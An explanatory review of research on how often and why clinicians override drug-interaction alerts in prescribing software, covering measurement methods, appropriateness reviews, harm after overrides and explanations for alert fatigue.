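
Whether clinicians accepted an alert depended far more on the particular drugs than on the severity rating. They accepted between 2.2% and 43.1% of high-severity alerts, depending on the drug classes. Isaac gives the example of a steroid with an anti-rheumatic drug, an alert that doctors almost always override. Doctors often use the two together for rheumatoid arthritis, and rheumatologists almost certainly know the added risk.

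The odds that a clinician would accept an interaction alert were also only 0.03 times as high if the patient had taken the drug before. Odds are the number of accepted alerts divided by the number of overridden ones, so the change in the acceptance rate depends on the starting rate. For example, if clinicians accepted 30% of alerts about new drugs, the odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.03 gives odds of 0.013, so they would accept only about 1.3% of alerts about drugs the patient had already taken.

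*Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (Weingart, Toth and colleagues, 2003), an earlier study at five primary care practices, had a similar result. The odds of an override were 17.74 times as high for renewals as for new prescriptions, although the confidence interval was wide (5.60 to 56.18).

The data from the three states are 20 years old, but some recent override rates are just as high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020.

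### What moves the rate

Many published override rates cover all medication alerts, of which interaction alerts may be a small part. Fierce Healthcare, in *Study: Half of CDS prescription alert overrides are inappropriate*, describes research on more than 150,000 outpatient alerts, only 16% of them about interactions. Clinicians overrode about half of all alerts, but 85% of those suggesting a substitute from the list of preferred drugs. Rates also vary widely within each type of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* gives ranges of 56.3 to 95.6% for interaction alerts and 46 to 95% for allergy alerts.

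A hospital can also change its override rate by choosing which alerts interrupt the doctor. *Improving acceptance of computerized prescribing alerts in ambulatory care* (Shah, Seger and colleagues, 2006) describes 31 Boston-area practices where only critical to high-severity alerts were allowed to interrupt. These made up 5,182 of 18,115 alerts, and clinicians accepted 67% of them. That is far better than the result in the three-state study, but it covers several types of alert. Villa Zapata and colleagues list an override rate of 58% for interaction alerts alone.

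The 67% acceptance rate also leaves out the 12,933 alerts that didn't interrupt anyone. If clinicians ignored all of those, counting them as overrides would raise the override rate from 33% of the interruptive alerts to 81% of all 18,115 alerts.

Override rates can be high even when a system interrupts doctors only for the most severe interactions. Van De Sijpe and colleagues studied Leuven's "very severe" alerts from 2019 to 2021 and found that doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409. A single combination, a newer oral anticoagulant with a low-molecular-weight heparin (an injected anticoagulant), accounted for 49.8% of these alerts, so one rule can heavily influence a hospital's override rate.

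Whether the patient is in a hospital or a clinic seems to matter less. In Villa Zapata and colleagues' list, the average override rate is 83% for the 15 inpatient studies with usable counts and 76% for the nine outpatient studies. But the inpatient rates range from 64% to 98% and the outpatient rates from 55% to 95%, so the setting is a poor predictor of a particular study's rate. One of the outpatient studies took place in Swiss community pharmacies, where pharmacists answered the alerts.

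The number of alerts differs much more between settings. At two Saudi hospitals, the software produced 323 alerts per 100 inpatient medication orders and 38 per 100 outpatient orders, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Inpatients' long drug lists give the software more pairs to check, and each new order can trigger an old warning again.

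Researchers have to decide how to handle repeated alerts. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors need a password from a pharmacist to override an alert about a contraindicated drug pair. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) found 1,449 of these alerts in a year's log. Some doctors had clicked "cancel" to dismiss the warning, discovered that they had cancelled the order, and entered it again. Others had cancelled to think it over and then reordered the same drugs.

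The researchers merged same-day repeats, which left 531 alerts. They then merged alerts for the same patient, drug pair and doctor across visits, which left 170. Doctors overrode 111 of these (65.3%), which is within the 49 to 96% range that the paper quotes from an older review. Without the merging, some doctors who eventually prescribed both drugs would have counted as accepting an earlier alert.

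### Changes after the click

A doctor may override an alert and then change the order an hour later. Researchers who count only clicks in the alert window record this as an override, but those who read the patient's chart may record it as an acceptance. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng found three studies of medication alerts that used both methods (*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, 2019). Including the chart raised the measured acceptance rate from 26% to 41% in one study, 40% to 66% in another and 18% to 47% in the third.

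Some researchers go further and count a doctor's choice of "will monitor" as acceptance. At the Saudi hospital, where doctors overrode 92.2% of alerts, the override rate would fall to 67% if the 27.1% of overrides with the reason "will adjust the dose as recommended" counted as acceptances. Counting the 33% with the reason "will monitor as recommended" as well would bring it down to 37%. Doctors at Partners did only some of what they said they would, so the share of alerts that doctors at the Saudi hospital actually disregarded is probably somewhere between 37% and 92.2%.

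Reviewing charts can also raise the measured override rate. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, sampled 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. The log listed 200 of them as overridden. When the researchers reviewed the records and counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override, the total rose to 355, or 92.9%.

Park and colleagues deliberately sampled similar numbers of overridden and non-overridden alerts, all from 20 alerts that doctors frequently override, and they left out interaction alerts. The 92.9% is therefore not an estimate for the whole department. Still, the sample shows that doctors often bring back an order they seem to have dropped.

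Villa Zapata and colleagues list two Massachusetts outpatient studies that appear to cover the same alerts but have different override rates. Each study covers 36 months and 24,849 alerts. They list 14,966 overrides (60%) for the Partners study by Slight and colleagues and 13,766 (55%) for the study by Beeler and colleagues. The difference of exactly 1,200 could come from a different counting rule or a typing error. The lower rate, 55.4% to one decimal place, matches the bottom of O'Sullivan and colleagues' range.

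### One log, three override rates

An invented log of 100 alerts shows how far the counting rule alone can move the rate. The alerts concern 50 patients, each with one interacting pair:

- For 15 patients, the doctor cancels the order in the alert window and doesn't return to it.
- For 5 patients, the doctor cancels the order, enters it again, and continues past the second alert.
- For 15 patients, the doctor continues past the alert but changes the order that afternoon as the alert advised.
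- For 15 patients, the doctor continues and changes nothing, and the same alert appears on four separate days.

Three researchers analyse this log. The first counts every click on "continue" as an override. The second counts an alert as overridden if the order behind it finally went ahead unchanged. The third uses the same test as the second but counts each patient only once.

| What the doctor did | Alerts | Overrides by click | Overrides by final order | Patients with an override |
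|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled for good | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |
| Cancelled, then reordered | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Continued, then changed the order | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 of 15 |
| Continued four times | 60 | 60 | 60 | 15 of 15 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 70 | 20 of 50 |
| Override rate | | 80% | 70% | 40% |

All three calculations are correct, and the patients' treatment is the same in each. The rate by click is useful for measuring how often alerts interrupt doctors without immediately changing the order. The rate by patient is more useful for finding out how many people end up taking both drugs.

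### A measure of responses, not errors

The override rate is one of the most common measures in this field, probably because software can calculate it from a log without anyone reading a chart. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found that only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

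Even an accurately counted override rate misses some effects of alerts. In *Clinicians' Assessments of Electronic Medication Safety Alerts in Ambulatory Care*, Weingart, Simchowitz and Shiman (2009) surveyed 184 Massachusetts clinicians who used a commercial prescribing system. In the previous month, 63% had acted on an alert in some way other than stopping or changing the prescription. About half had counselled a patient about possible reactions, and a third had changed how they monitored someone. The clinicians were reporting from memory and may have made themselves look better, but none of these actions would lower the override rate.

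The override rate is still useful for comparing alerts within one system, as long as the counting method stays the same. If doctors accept 43% of the alerts for one pair of drug classes and 2% for another, the hospital has good reason to review the second alert. It may find that the alert is useless, or that doctors are missing a real danger.

Two doctors can both override 73% of alerts but differ in how many relevant ones they act on. Suppose each sees 100 alerts, of which 27 are relevant to the patient, the same share as in New South Wales. The first doctor recognises all 27, changes those orders and overrides the other alerts. The second accepts 27 alerts at random without reading them, so on average she changes about 7 of the orders that need attention and leaves the other 20 unchanged.

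## Which overrides are justified and which harm patients

To tell these two doctors apart, someone has to read their patients' records and decide which overrides were clinically justified. Researchers who have done this, with samples of very different sizes, have judged anywhere from none to nearly all of the interaction overrides appropriate. Much of this variation comes from how they chose the overrides and what they expected of the doctor.

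### How reviewers judge an override

At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, clinicians in six intensive care units saw 24,231 alerts of five types between July 2016 and April 2017 and overrode 88.5% of them. Because reading charts is slow, researchers reviewed a sample of 2,448 overrides, all from alerts they had picked in advance, partly for their frequency and the severity of the possible harm. Nearly three-quarters of the sampled overrides involved interaction alerts. Most of these concerned drugs that lengthen the QTc interval, which is measured on a heart tracing (ECG) and shows how long the heart takes to reset between beats. A very long QTc can lead to a fatal heart rhythm.

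The researchers then wrote criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines, earlier studies and the experience of a group from several professions. Relevant facts included the patient's sex, their QTc before taking the drugs, and whether they had taken the drug before without trouble. An override for a dying patient who was receiving a drug only for comfort counted as appropriate if the dose was reasonable.

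Two clinical pharmacists separately applied the criteria to every override. They discussed their disagreements, and a physician settled any that remained. The reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate.

Researchers usually report how well the reviewers agreed as Cohen's kappa, another measure that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

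Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all the answers are the same. In *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007) had two pharmacists rate the reasons that doctors typed at six Veterans Affairs medical centers. Before discussion, the pharmacists agreed on almost 92% of their ratings, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.42. If both numbers describe the same yes-or-no ratings, chance agreement must have been about 86%. Two raters would reach that level without reading the reasons if each randomly gave the more common answer 92.5% of the time.

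The intensive care study reports 92.1% agreement between pharmacists and a kappa of 0.89, but these figures are inconsistent if the pharmacists chose between only two answers. With about 82% of overrides judged appropriate, 92.1% agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.74, which is still good but not the "almost perfect" agreement the researchers describe.

### What agreement leaves open

A high kappa means that two people applied a rule in the same way, but the rule can still be a poor test of safe prescribing.

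Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides*, report an extreme case from the same hospital's intensive care units. They studied overrides where clinicians had chosen "inaccurate warning" as the reason. Reviewers assessed 93 of these, 15 of which involved interactions, and their agreement was high enough to give a kappa of 0.87. They judged all 15 interaction overrides inappropriate because each combination put the patient at risk of the harm in question, and they applied this standard however rare the harm was.

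Under that rule, an override would count as inappropriate even if the doctor sensibly judged that an urgent need for an antibiotic outweighed a tiny risk. It would be appropriate only if the alert was factually wrong. Rehr and colleagues give the example of an alert about giving intravenous ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, with an antacid. That alert is wrong because the two drugs interact only if the patient swallows both. The 0% therefore reflects the accuracy of 15 alerts and has little bearing on how often doctors are right to override.

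### The doctors who overrode most

Slight and colleagues also reviewed an unusual sample of overrides, drawn from 24,849 interaction alerts at Partners from 2009 to 2011. Clinicians had accepted 40% of these alerts. The researchers ranked the clinicians with at least 20 alerts by override rate and randomly selected eight overrides from each of the top 62. This gave 496 overrides for 438 patients, or 3.3% of all overrides.

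A panel of physicians and pharmacists first judged whether each of the 496 overrides was appropriate, based mainly on how dangerous the drug pair was according to the evidence and several reference sources. They found 338 (68.2%) appropriate and 158 inappropriate. Of the inappropriate overrides, 45 risked a sharp fall in blood pressure, 34 risked serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of serotonin activity) and 26 risked damage to the heart or its rhythm.

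Reviewers then checked the charts, only for the 338 overrides that had passed the first sorting, to see whether the clinicians had done what they said they would. The study's kappa of 0.84 comes from this chart review, so it measures agreement about follow-through, not about the first sorting.

Because the panel had already passed the drug pair, an override could count as appropriate even if the doctor promised a blood test and forgot it. The records showed the intended action in 214 of the 338 cases (63.3%). If an override had to pass the panel and also lead to the promised action, only 214 of the 496 (43.1%) would qualify.

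Studying only the clinicians who override most often probably lowers the measured share of appropriate overrides. Suppose two doctors each see 100 alerts, 30 of which call for a changed order. One overrides 95 without reading them, so about 30% of her overrides are mistakes. The other reads them all and accepts 40, including 27 of the 30 that call for a change, so 3 of her 60 overrides (5%) are mistakes. If the 62 clinicians resemble the first doctor, the share of appropriate overrides across the whole network is higher than 68.2%.

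The bias could also go the other way, because a doctor who spends the year renewing the same harmless combinations would have a very high override rate and hardly any bad overrides. Slight and colleagues have no comparison between frequent overriders and other clinicians. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs and kidney function, allowed that comparison by taking 200 of its 300 overrides from frequent overriders and 100 from other clinicians.

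Thirty-seven of the 62 clinicians had at least three inappropriate overrides out of eight. Despite their seniority, staff physicians carried out the intended action after 47% of their appropriate overrides, compared with 75% for everyone else.

The share of overrides that are appropriate also depends on the quality of the alerts. A hospital that improves its alerts could see this share fall, because fewer of the remaining alerts are right to override. Partners, for example, had already removed many unimportant warnings. The effect is clearer in the Boston intensive care study's alerts about unsuitable drugs for older patients. Clinicians overrode only 2.3% of these alerts, and reviewers judged 14.3% of the overrides they examined appropriate. These were arguably the best alerts in the study, because clinicians almost always followed them and most of the few overrides were mistakes.

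### From 0 to 95 percent

The systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies published up to 2019. Its abstract states that reviewers judged between 0% and 95% of interaction overrides appropriate. The 0% comes from the 15 "inaccurate warning" overrides. The 95% doesn't appear among the interaction results in the review's own table, where the highest value is 84%. Several other entries differ from the original papers:

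| Entry | In the review | In the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate in Slight and colleagues | 53.4% in one table, 60% in another | 60.2%; the 53.4% is the share of reviewed overrides that came from the ten most common pairs of drug classes |
| Interaction override rate in *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* | 94.6% | 89.4%, for high-severity alerts |
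| Appropriate overrides in the same study | 63.5% | Reviewers judged 36.5% of the alerts inappropriate |
| Adverse drug events in the same study | "Increased" after inappropriate overrides | None after 67 heeded alerts and 3 after 122 overrides, which could easily be chance |

The 63.5% seems to be 100 minus 36.5, which almost reverses the meaning. If an alert is inappropriate, a doctor is usually right to override it. According to Grizzle and colleagues, the reviewers in that study judged 95.6% of the overrides appropriate. The 95% in the abstract may come from this figure, although the review doesn't give a source for it.

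Two more entries look doubtful. The review lists 59.6% of overrides as appropriate in an emergency department and 40.4% on the general wards of the same hospital. These add up to exactly 100%, so they may be shares of one total rather than separate rates. The review also lists an outpatient study with the same dates and the same 60.2% override rate as Slight and colleagues, but with only 12% of interaction overrides appropriate. The two studies probably drew on the same alerts, so either their reviewers used very different criteria or the 12% is a copying error. An error is plausible because the same row also lists 12% for kidney alerts.

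Without the doubtful entries and the 15 special cases, the share of interaction-alert overrides judged appropriate in the review ranges from 62% to 84%. Studies outside the review extend that range in both directions. Edrees, Amato and colleagues (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, examined the most serious alerts in a hospital's new software, including some for drug combinations that had previously triggered hard stops. According to a summary by Van De Sijpe and colleagues, clinicians overrode 87.3% of the highest-severity alerts, and only 45.4% of the overrides were appropriate. At their own hospital in Leuven, Van De Sijpe and colleagues report that 96.8% of overrides were appropriate.

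The criteria account for much of the difference:

| Study | Overrides reviewed | What made an override inappropriate | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehr and colleagues | 15 with the reason "inaccurate warning" | Any risk of the harm, however rare | 0% |
| Slight and colleagues | 496 from the 62 most frequent overriders | Mainly a drug pair that the panel considered too dangerous | 68.2% |
| Boston intensive care study | About 1,800 interaction overrides, from alerts picked in advance | Failing criteria that included patient details such as QTc | 82% |
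| Van De Sijpe and colleagues | 14,320 "very severe" alerts, checked in daily work | A pharmacist saw a need to advise the doctor | 96.8% |

A hospital can't assume that any of these percentages matches its own share of justified overrides. It would have to review a sample of its own overrides, using criteria its clinicians accept.

### "Will monitor"

The reasons that doctors record seem easier to use for judging overrides, because the software can collect them automatically. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* lists them for 6,551 overrides at a Saudi hospital. Doctors said they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose in 3,949 of them and chose "the patient has already tolerated the combination" in another 1,690. They selected no reason for 854 overrides (13%).

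The Saudi researchers didn't check whether the monitoring took place. If the doctors kept their promises as often as those at Partners (35.5% for monitoring and 60% for doses), they broke about 2,100 of the 3,949 promises. The real number could be much lower, because all the Saudi patients were in hospital, where blood tests and ECGs are easier to arrange than in a primary care clinic.

"Already tolerated" was justified more often at Partners. Slight and colleagues accepted this reason if five half-lives of the newer drug had passed. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug, and a regular dose builds up to nearly its full level after five. Sixty-three of 78 overrides (80.8%) met this test. In some of the others, the researchers found no sign that the patient had ever taken the two drugs together, and they suspect that some doctors picked a reason at random to get past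 the screen.

A doctor who doesn't record a reason for an override may still have had one. When clinicians at Partners chose "other" and left the explanation blank, researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes in 70 of 80 cases. In 47 of them, the patient had been prescribed both drugs before.

At the Veterans Affairs centers, doctors' reasons for overriding alerts were supposed to help the pharmacist who checked the order next. Grizzle and colleagues collected 291,890 overrides from July 2003 to June 2004, of which 72% were for interactions rated critical. Doctors had to type a reason for those, but 53% of the fields were blank, possibly because the software accepted a single space as an answer.

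The two pharmacists rated a reason as useful if the doctor clearly knew about the interaction and had done something to reduce the risk. Only 20% of the critical overrides came with such a reason. Even when doctors typed something, the pharmacists found it useful only about 43% of the time. They usually didn't rate "Patient has been taking combination" as useful, because a pharmacist would still have to phone and ask whether the patient had been well on it.

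The pharmacists didn't see any medical records, so their ratings measure the quality of the doctors' explanations rather than their prescribing. Grizzle and colleagues suggest that the software should generate reminders for laboratory tests when a drug combination requires monitoring, which would at least help doctors who write "will monitor" remember to do it.

### Second checks in Leuven

Van De Sijpe and colleagues had pharmacists review 14,320 overrides while the patients were still in treatment. The pharmacists wrote a recommendation for 453 (3.2%) and let the rest stand. Doctors accepted 79.2% of the recommendations, so they changed their initial decision in roughly 360 cases.

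More than half of the reviewed overrides, 8,159, were of alerts about prescribing a newer oral anticoagulant with another anticoagulant. Doctors mostly typed "no concurrent therapy", meaning they were replacing one drug with the other. They were nearly always right, and the software had raised the alert only because both drugs fell within its 14-day window. But in 88 cases where doctors gave this reason, the patient was on both drugs and had a high risk of major bleeding. The doctors accepted all 88 of the pharmacists' recommendations, which suggests they had overlooked the problem and hadn't meant to combine the drugs.

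The justified overrides in Leuven also include alerts that may have worked. If a doctor overrides an alert but stops one of the drugs or orders an ECG before the pharmacist reviews the case, the pharmacist has nothing left to recommend. Van De Sijpe and colleagues therefore warn that their high override rate doesn't mean all the overridden alerts were irrelevant.

The 96.8% is also a generous estimate, because the pharmacists may have accepted some overrides that a research team with more time would have questioned. The share that needed advice varied widely between drug pairs, from 1.1% for the largest anticoagulant group to 12.6% for certain cholesterol drugs with certain antibiotics and 15.9% for the epilepsy drug valproic acid with carbapenem antibiotics. The override rates don't reflect this difference, since doctors overrode between 86% and 93% of the alerts in all three groups.

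### Harm after an override

Most studies of whether overrides are appropriate don't follow patients long enough to see whether anyone came to harm. An early exception is *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care*, which compared patient charts for 67 allergy and interaction alerts that physicians heeded and 122 that they overrode. The researchers found no adverse drug events among the heeded alerts and three (2.5%) among the overridden ones.

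That difference is too small to mean much. If three events fell at random among the 189 charts, all three would land in the override group 27% of the time. The result also can't show that overriding is safe. With so few charts, the true rate could be as high as about 7% after overrides (122 charts) and about 5% after heeded alerts (67 charts).

In the much larger Boston intensive care study, patients received the drug after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides, and reviewers found an adverse drug event after 56 of those (3.4%). They considered only four events definite. The other 52 might have had another cause, such as the illness that had put the patient in intensive care. The reviewers who judged the harm didn't know whether their colleagues had called the override appropriate.

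The study's best-known result is a rate of 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* gives the rates for each of the five alert types, and the two overall figures are simple averages of those rates. Dose alerts, with four events, therefore count as much as interaction alerts, which made up most of the sample. For interaction alerts alone, the rates were 11.4 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.0 per 100 appropriate ones.

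The interaction rates make it possible to estimate where the harm occurs. The following table applies them to 1,000 overrides and assumes that 82% are appropriate, as in the study:

| Interaction overrides | Number | Adverse drug events per 100 | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 820 | 2.0 | 16 |
| Inappropriate | 180 | 11.4 | 21 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.7 | 37 |

Overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate are nearly six times as likely to precede an adverse drug event as those they judged appropriate, but almost nine in ten inappropriate overrides are not followed by one. Appropriate overrides are much more common, so they precede more than 40% of the events. Many patients would therefore still have an adverse drug event even if doctors avoided every inappropriate override.

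An earlier, smaller study in the hospital's intensive care units also linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. In a study of dose alerts at the same hospital, there were 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. These results suggest that the reviewers were identifying riskier situations, which gives the criteria some support that a kappa can't provide.

### Do inappropriate overrides cause the harm?

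The association between inappropriate overrides and adverse drug events in the intensive care study may come partly from how the study defined those terms. The patient's QTc before treatment was one of the criteria for judging an override. A QTc above 500 milliseconds during treatment counted as an adverse drug event, even if the patient felt nothing, and 36 of the 56 events were QTc prolongation. A patient who starts with a long QTc is more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to go above 500 milliseconds, whatever the doctor prescribes.

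The researchers adjusted for age, sex and an organ failure score, but not for the starting QTc. After these adjustments, the odds of an adverse drug event were 6.14 times as high with an inappropriate override (95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71). Inappropriate overrides were also associated with intensive care stays that were 2.25 days longer. The adverse events may have prolonged the stays, but sicker patients stay longer anyway and have more time to develop complications.

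The study also lacks a comparison with patients whose doctors accepted the alert. A doctor who cancels a sedative because of its effect on the heart still has an agitated patient to treat, and the alternative drug has its own risks. If inappropriate overrides caused the entire difference in the interaction rates, avoiding 100 of them would prevent about nine adverse drug events, many of them abnormal heart tracings without symptoms. The true number is probably lower, but this study cannot show by how much.

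The reviewers will have missed some harm because they followed patients only until discharge. Muscle damage from taking simvastatin with a drug that slows its breakdown, for example, usually takes longer to appear than an intensive care stay lasts. The reviewers found no adverse drug events from anticoagulant interactions, often because the doctor was stopping one anticoagulant while starting the other, as in Leuven.

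The only life-threatening event in the study was a cardiac arrest. The patient was taking ritonavir, an HIV drug, when a clinician overrode an interaction alert and added trazodone, a sedating antidepressant. The patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient went into ventricular fibrillation and died a few days later. The reviewers classed the event as possibly related to the override. The drugs may well have contributed, but the patient's QTc was already prolonged on admission, at 535 milliseconds, before the patient received trazodone or quetiapine.

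## Why clinicians dismiss alerts, including important ones

When a clinician overrides an important alert, researchers usually blame alert fatigue, a decline in attention that they attribute to too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. The term covers several problems. A doctor who has stopped trusting alerts needs more accurate ones, while a doctor who gets ten at once may only need fewer at a time. Doctors also override many alerts because they recognize them as irrelevant, not because they are fatigued.

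### Five explanations

Suppose a doctor overrides the alert for warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. She may have judged correctly that the patient will be safe with extra blood tests. She may have learned to distrust alerts because the last twenty were false alarms, or closed the window from habit before reading the drug names. She may have been too busy with other work to think about it. Or the alert may have been too confusing or badly timed for her to use.

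| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Sound judgment | Doctors override irrelevant alerts and act on nearly all the relevant ones |
| Learned distrust | Doctors override more alerts of all kinds as the share of false alarms grows |
| Habit | Doctors respond quickly, can't recall the text, and treat relevant and irrelevant alerts alike |
| Overload | Doctors miss more relevant alerts when they are busy or get several at once |
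| Poor wording or timing | Even attentive doctors make mistakes, and make fewer after a redesign |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same doctor, since distrust can turn into habit after a few months. All five are consistent with a high override rate when most alerts are irrelevant, so researchers can't tell them apart from the rate alone. They also need to know which relevant alerts doctors miss, how doctors respond to repeated alerts, and whether those responses change over time.

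### Reason's accident model

In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs (2009) recalls the complaints that led to her research. In 2003, when she was in charge of the order-entry project at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, doctors there told her that the software produced too many useless alerts and admitted that they often overrode them without reading them.

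Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on overrides and interpreted them using the psychologist James Reason's model of accidents (2006, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*). Reason calls the last human mistake before an accident an active failure. With alerts, an active failure occurs when the doctor ignores the warning, misunderstands it or clicks the wrong button.

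Error-producing conditions make such mistakes more likely. They include software problems, such as too many false alarms, missing alerts, unclear text, needless interruptions and clumsy screens, as well as distrust, fatigue and lack of time among doctors. These conditions arise from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that managers and designers unintentionally created earlier. For example, a hospital may have trained its doctors badly or let them wrongly believe that a pharmacist checks every order.

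A missed alert harms the patient only if the other safeguards also fail. If a doctor misses the warfarin alert, a pharmacist may still catch the problem, and if the pharmacist misses it, a blood test may reveal the rising INR before the patient bleeds.

The model helps a hospital look beyond the doctor for causes, but it doesn't measure how much each cause matters. In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues found no studies of the mental processes behind overrides. They also found no relationship between the number of alerts in a study and the share doctors overrode, but they had few studies to compare.

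### An overdose in San Francisco

*The Digital Doctor* (2015), by Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a case there in which several safeguards failed in a row. In July 2013, a 16-year-old patient needed his usual dose of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, one tablet containing 160 mg of trimethoprim. He weighed 38.6 kg, and hospital policy required weight-based orders for patients under 40 kg. The resident's first order came to 193 mg, which didn't match the tablet, so a pharmacist asked her to change it to 160 mg. She typed "160" without noticing that the unit was still milligrams per kilogram, which made the dose 160 × 38.6 = 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets.

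The resident saw an overdose alert and clicked past it. The pharmacist, who was expecting a corrected order, also clicked past an alert and approved the dose. A robot then packed the tablets. The nurse thought the number of tablets was strange. But when she scanned the packets, the bar-code system confirmed that they matched the order, and she gave them to the patient. He had a seizure several hours later and survived.

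These were dose alerts, not interaction alerts, and a 39-fold overdose is a much clearer mistake than most interacting drug pairs, which doctors sometimes have good reason to prescribe. Sound judgment cannot explain why two trained people clicked past the warning in this case.

The other explanations all remain possible. According to Wachter, the hospital's pharmacists got alerts on nearly half of roughly 350,000 medication orders a month, so they had many chances to learn to distrust alerts or dismiss them out of habit. He also notes a design problem: the alert for this enormous overdose looked much like one for a trivial excess. Each person could also assume that someone else had checked the order, and the nurse's bar-code scan could only confirm that the tablets matched the order.

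### Eighteen residents in a simulation

To find out what doctors think when they respond to alerts, van der Sijs watched 18 residents at Erasmus enter 36 orders for six test patients. The residents believed they were testing the software's usability. They worked under time pressure in a noisy room, and a pager interrupted them. The orders were designed to set off 13 alerts: eight for interactions, three for overdoses and two for duplicate drugs. Six of the alerts called for a change to the order, and it was correct to override the other seven. Immediately afterwards, van der Sijs and her colleagues asked the residents why they had responded as they did.

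The researchers counted a response as incorrect if either the action or the reason for it was wrong. By that standard, the residents handled 30% of alerts incorrectly. They often overrode an alert and planned to monitor the patient, but named the wrong blood test or measurement.

The researchers then sorted the errors by how much conscious thought went into them. In a skill-based error, the resident acted automatically and couldn't explain why. In a rule-based error, the resident applied an "if this, then that" rule that was wrong or didn't fit the case. In a knowledge-based error, the resident worked through an unfamiliar problem and got it wrong. Rule-based errors made up 63% of the total, which suggests that most mistakes came from faulty reasoning about an alert the resident had noticed.

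In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite the same simulation as evidence of fatigue, writing that residents mishandled "8 of 211 alerts (13%)" through automatic action. But 8 of 211 is 3.8%. The 13% is probably the share of errors, because 30% of the 211 alerts is about 63 errors, and 8 of 63 is 13%. If so, automatic clicking explains about one error in eight.

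Clinicians may well dismiss alerts out of habit more often on a real ward than in this study, where the residents knew someone was watching and saw 13 alerts in under an hour, not thousands in a year. Even so, about a quarter of the residents showed signs of alert fatigue. Residents also overrode one alert several times without noticing it when it was the second of two on the same screen. A hospital could prevent this mistake by changing the layout.

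The high share of faulty rules matters when choosing a remedy, because removing other alerts won't by itself help a resident who reads the warning and orders the wrong test. She needs training, or an alert that names the right test.

### Repeated alerts and busy clinicians

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate two versions of alert fatigue. In the first, which they call cognitive overload, clinicians get more information than they can sort through, much of it useless. In the second, desensitization, clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they see it.

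One study examined records from a network of community health centers in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians, about 326,000 drug interaction and allergy alerts, and almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests. Clinicians typically accepted 19% of the reminders but less than 1% of the drug alerts.

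The results were clearest for reminders, where each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). This is a relative change, so if one clinician accepts 20% of reminders, a similar clinician who averages one more per visit would accept about 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower, again in relative terms, for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year.

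About a third of the drug alerts were repeats. Acceptance fell by an estimated 16% for each five-point rise in the share of repeats (ratio 0.84, 0.68 to 1.03). That was slightly more than for reminders, but the fall could have been due to chance. Clinicians accepted so few drug alerts that the rate had little room to fall.

Neither the number of patients nor the number of visits per year predicted whether clinicians accepted alerts. An earlier study also counts against a simple link between workload and overrides. Physicians with fewer patient encounters were more likely to ignore alerts, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The effect of provider characteristics on the responses to medication-related decision support*, a summary on a US government patient safety site.

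Yearly visit totals are a poor measure of overload. A doctor who sees 3,000 patients at a steady pace may have more time to think than one who sees 1,000 in a few chaotic sessions. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' averages, so they couldn't test whether the same clinician ignores more alerts on a busy afternoon.

One result contradicts the overload explanation. Clinicians who got one more drug alert per visit accepted reminders at almost twice the rate (rate ratio 1.91, 1.39 to 2.64). The researchers suspect that an unmeasured difference between clinicians, such as having patients who take many drugs, explains this result. That is plausible, but such differences could also explain part of the effects that support the overload explanation.

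After overriding the first drug alert for a patient, clinicians overrode 99.9% of the repeats. They may have stopped reading the alerts, or they may have checked the interaction carefully the first time and had no new reason for concern. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* reported low acceptance of alerts about drugs the patient had taken before, which could have either explanation. To tell sound judgment from habit, researchers would have to check whether the patient's condition had changed since the first alert.

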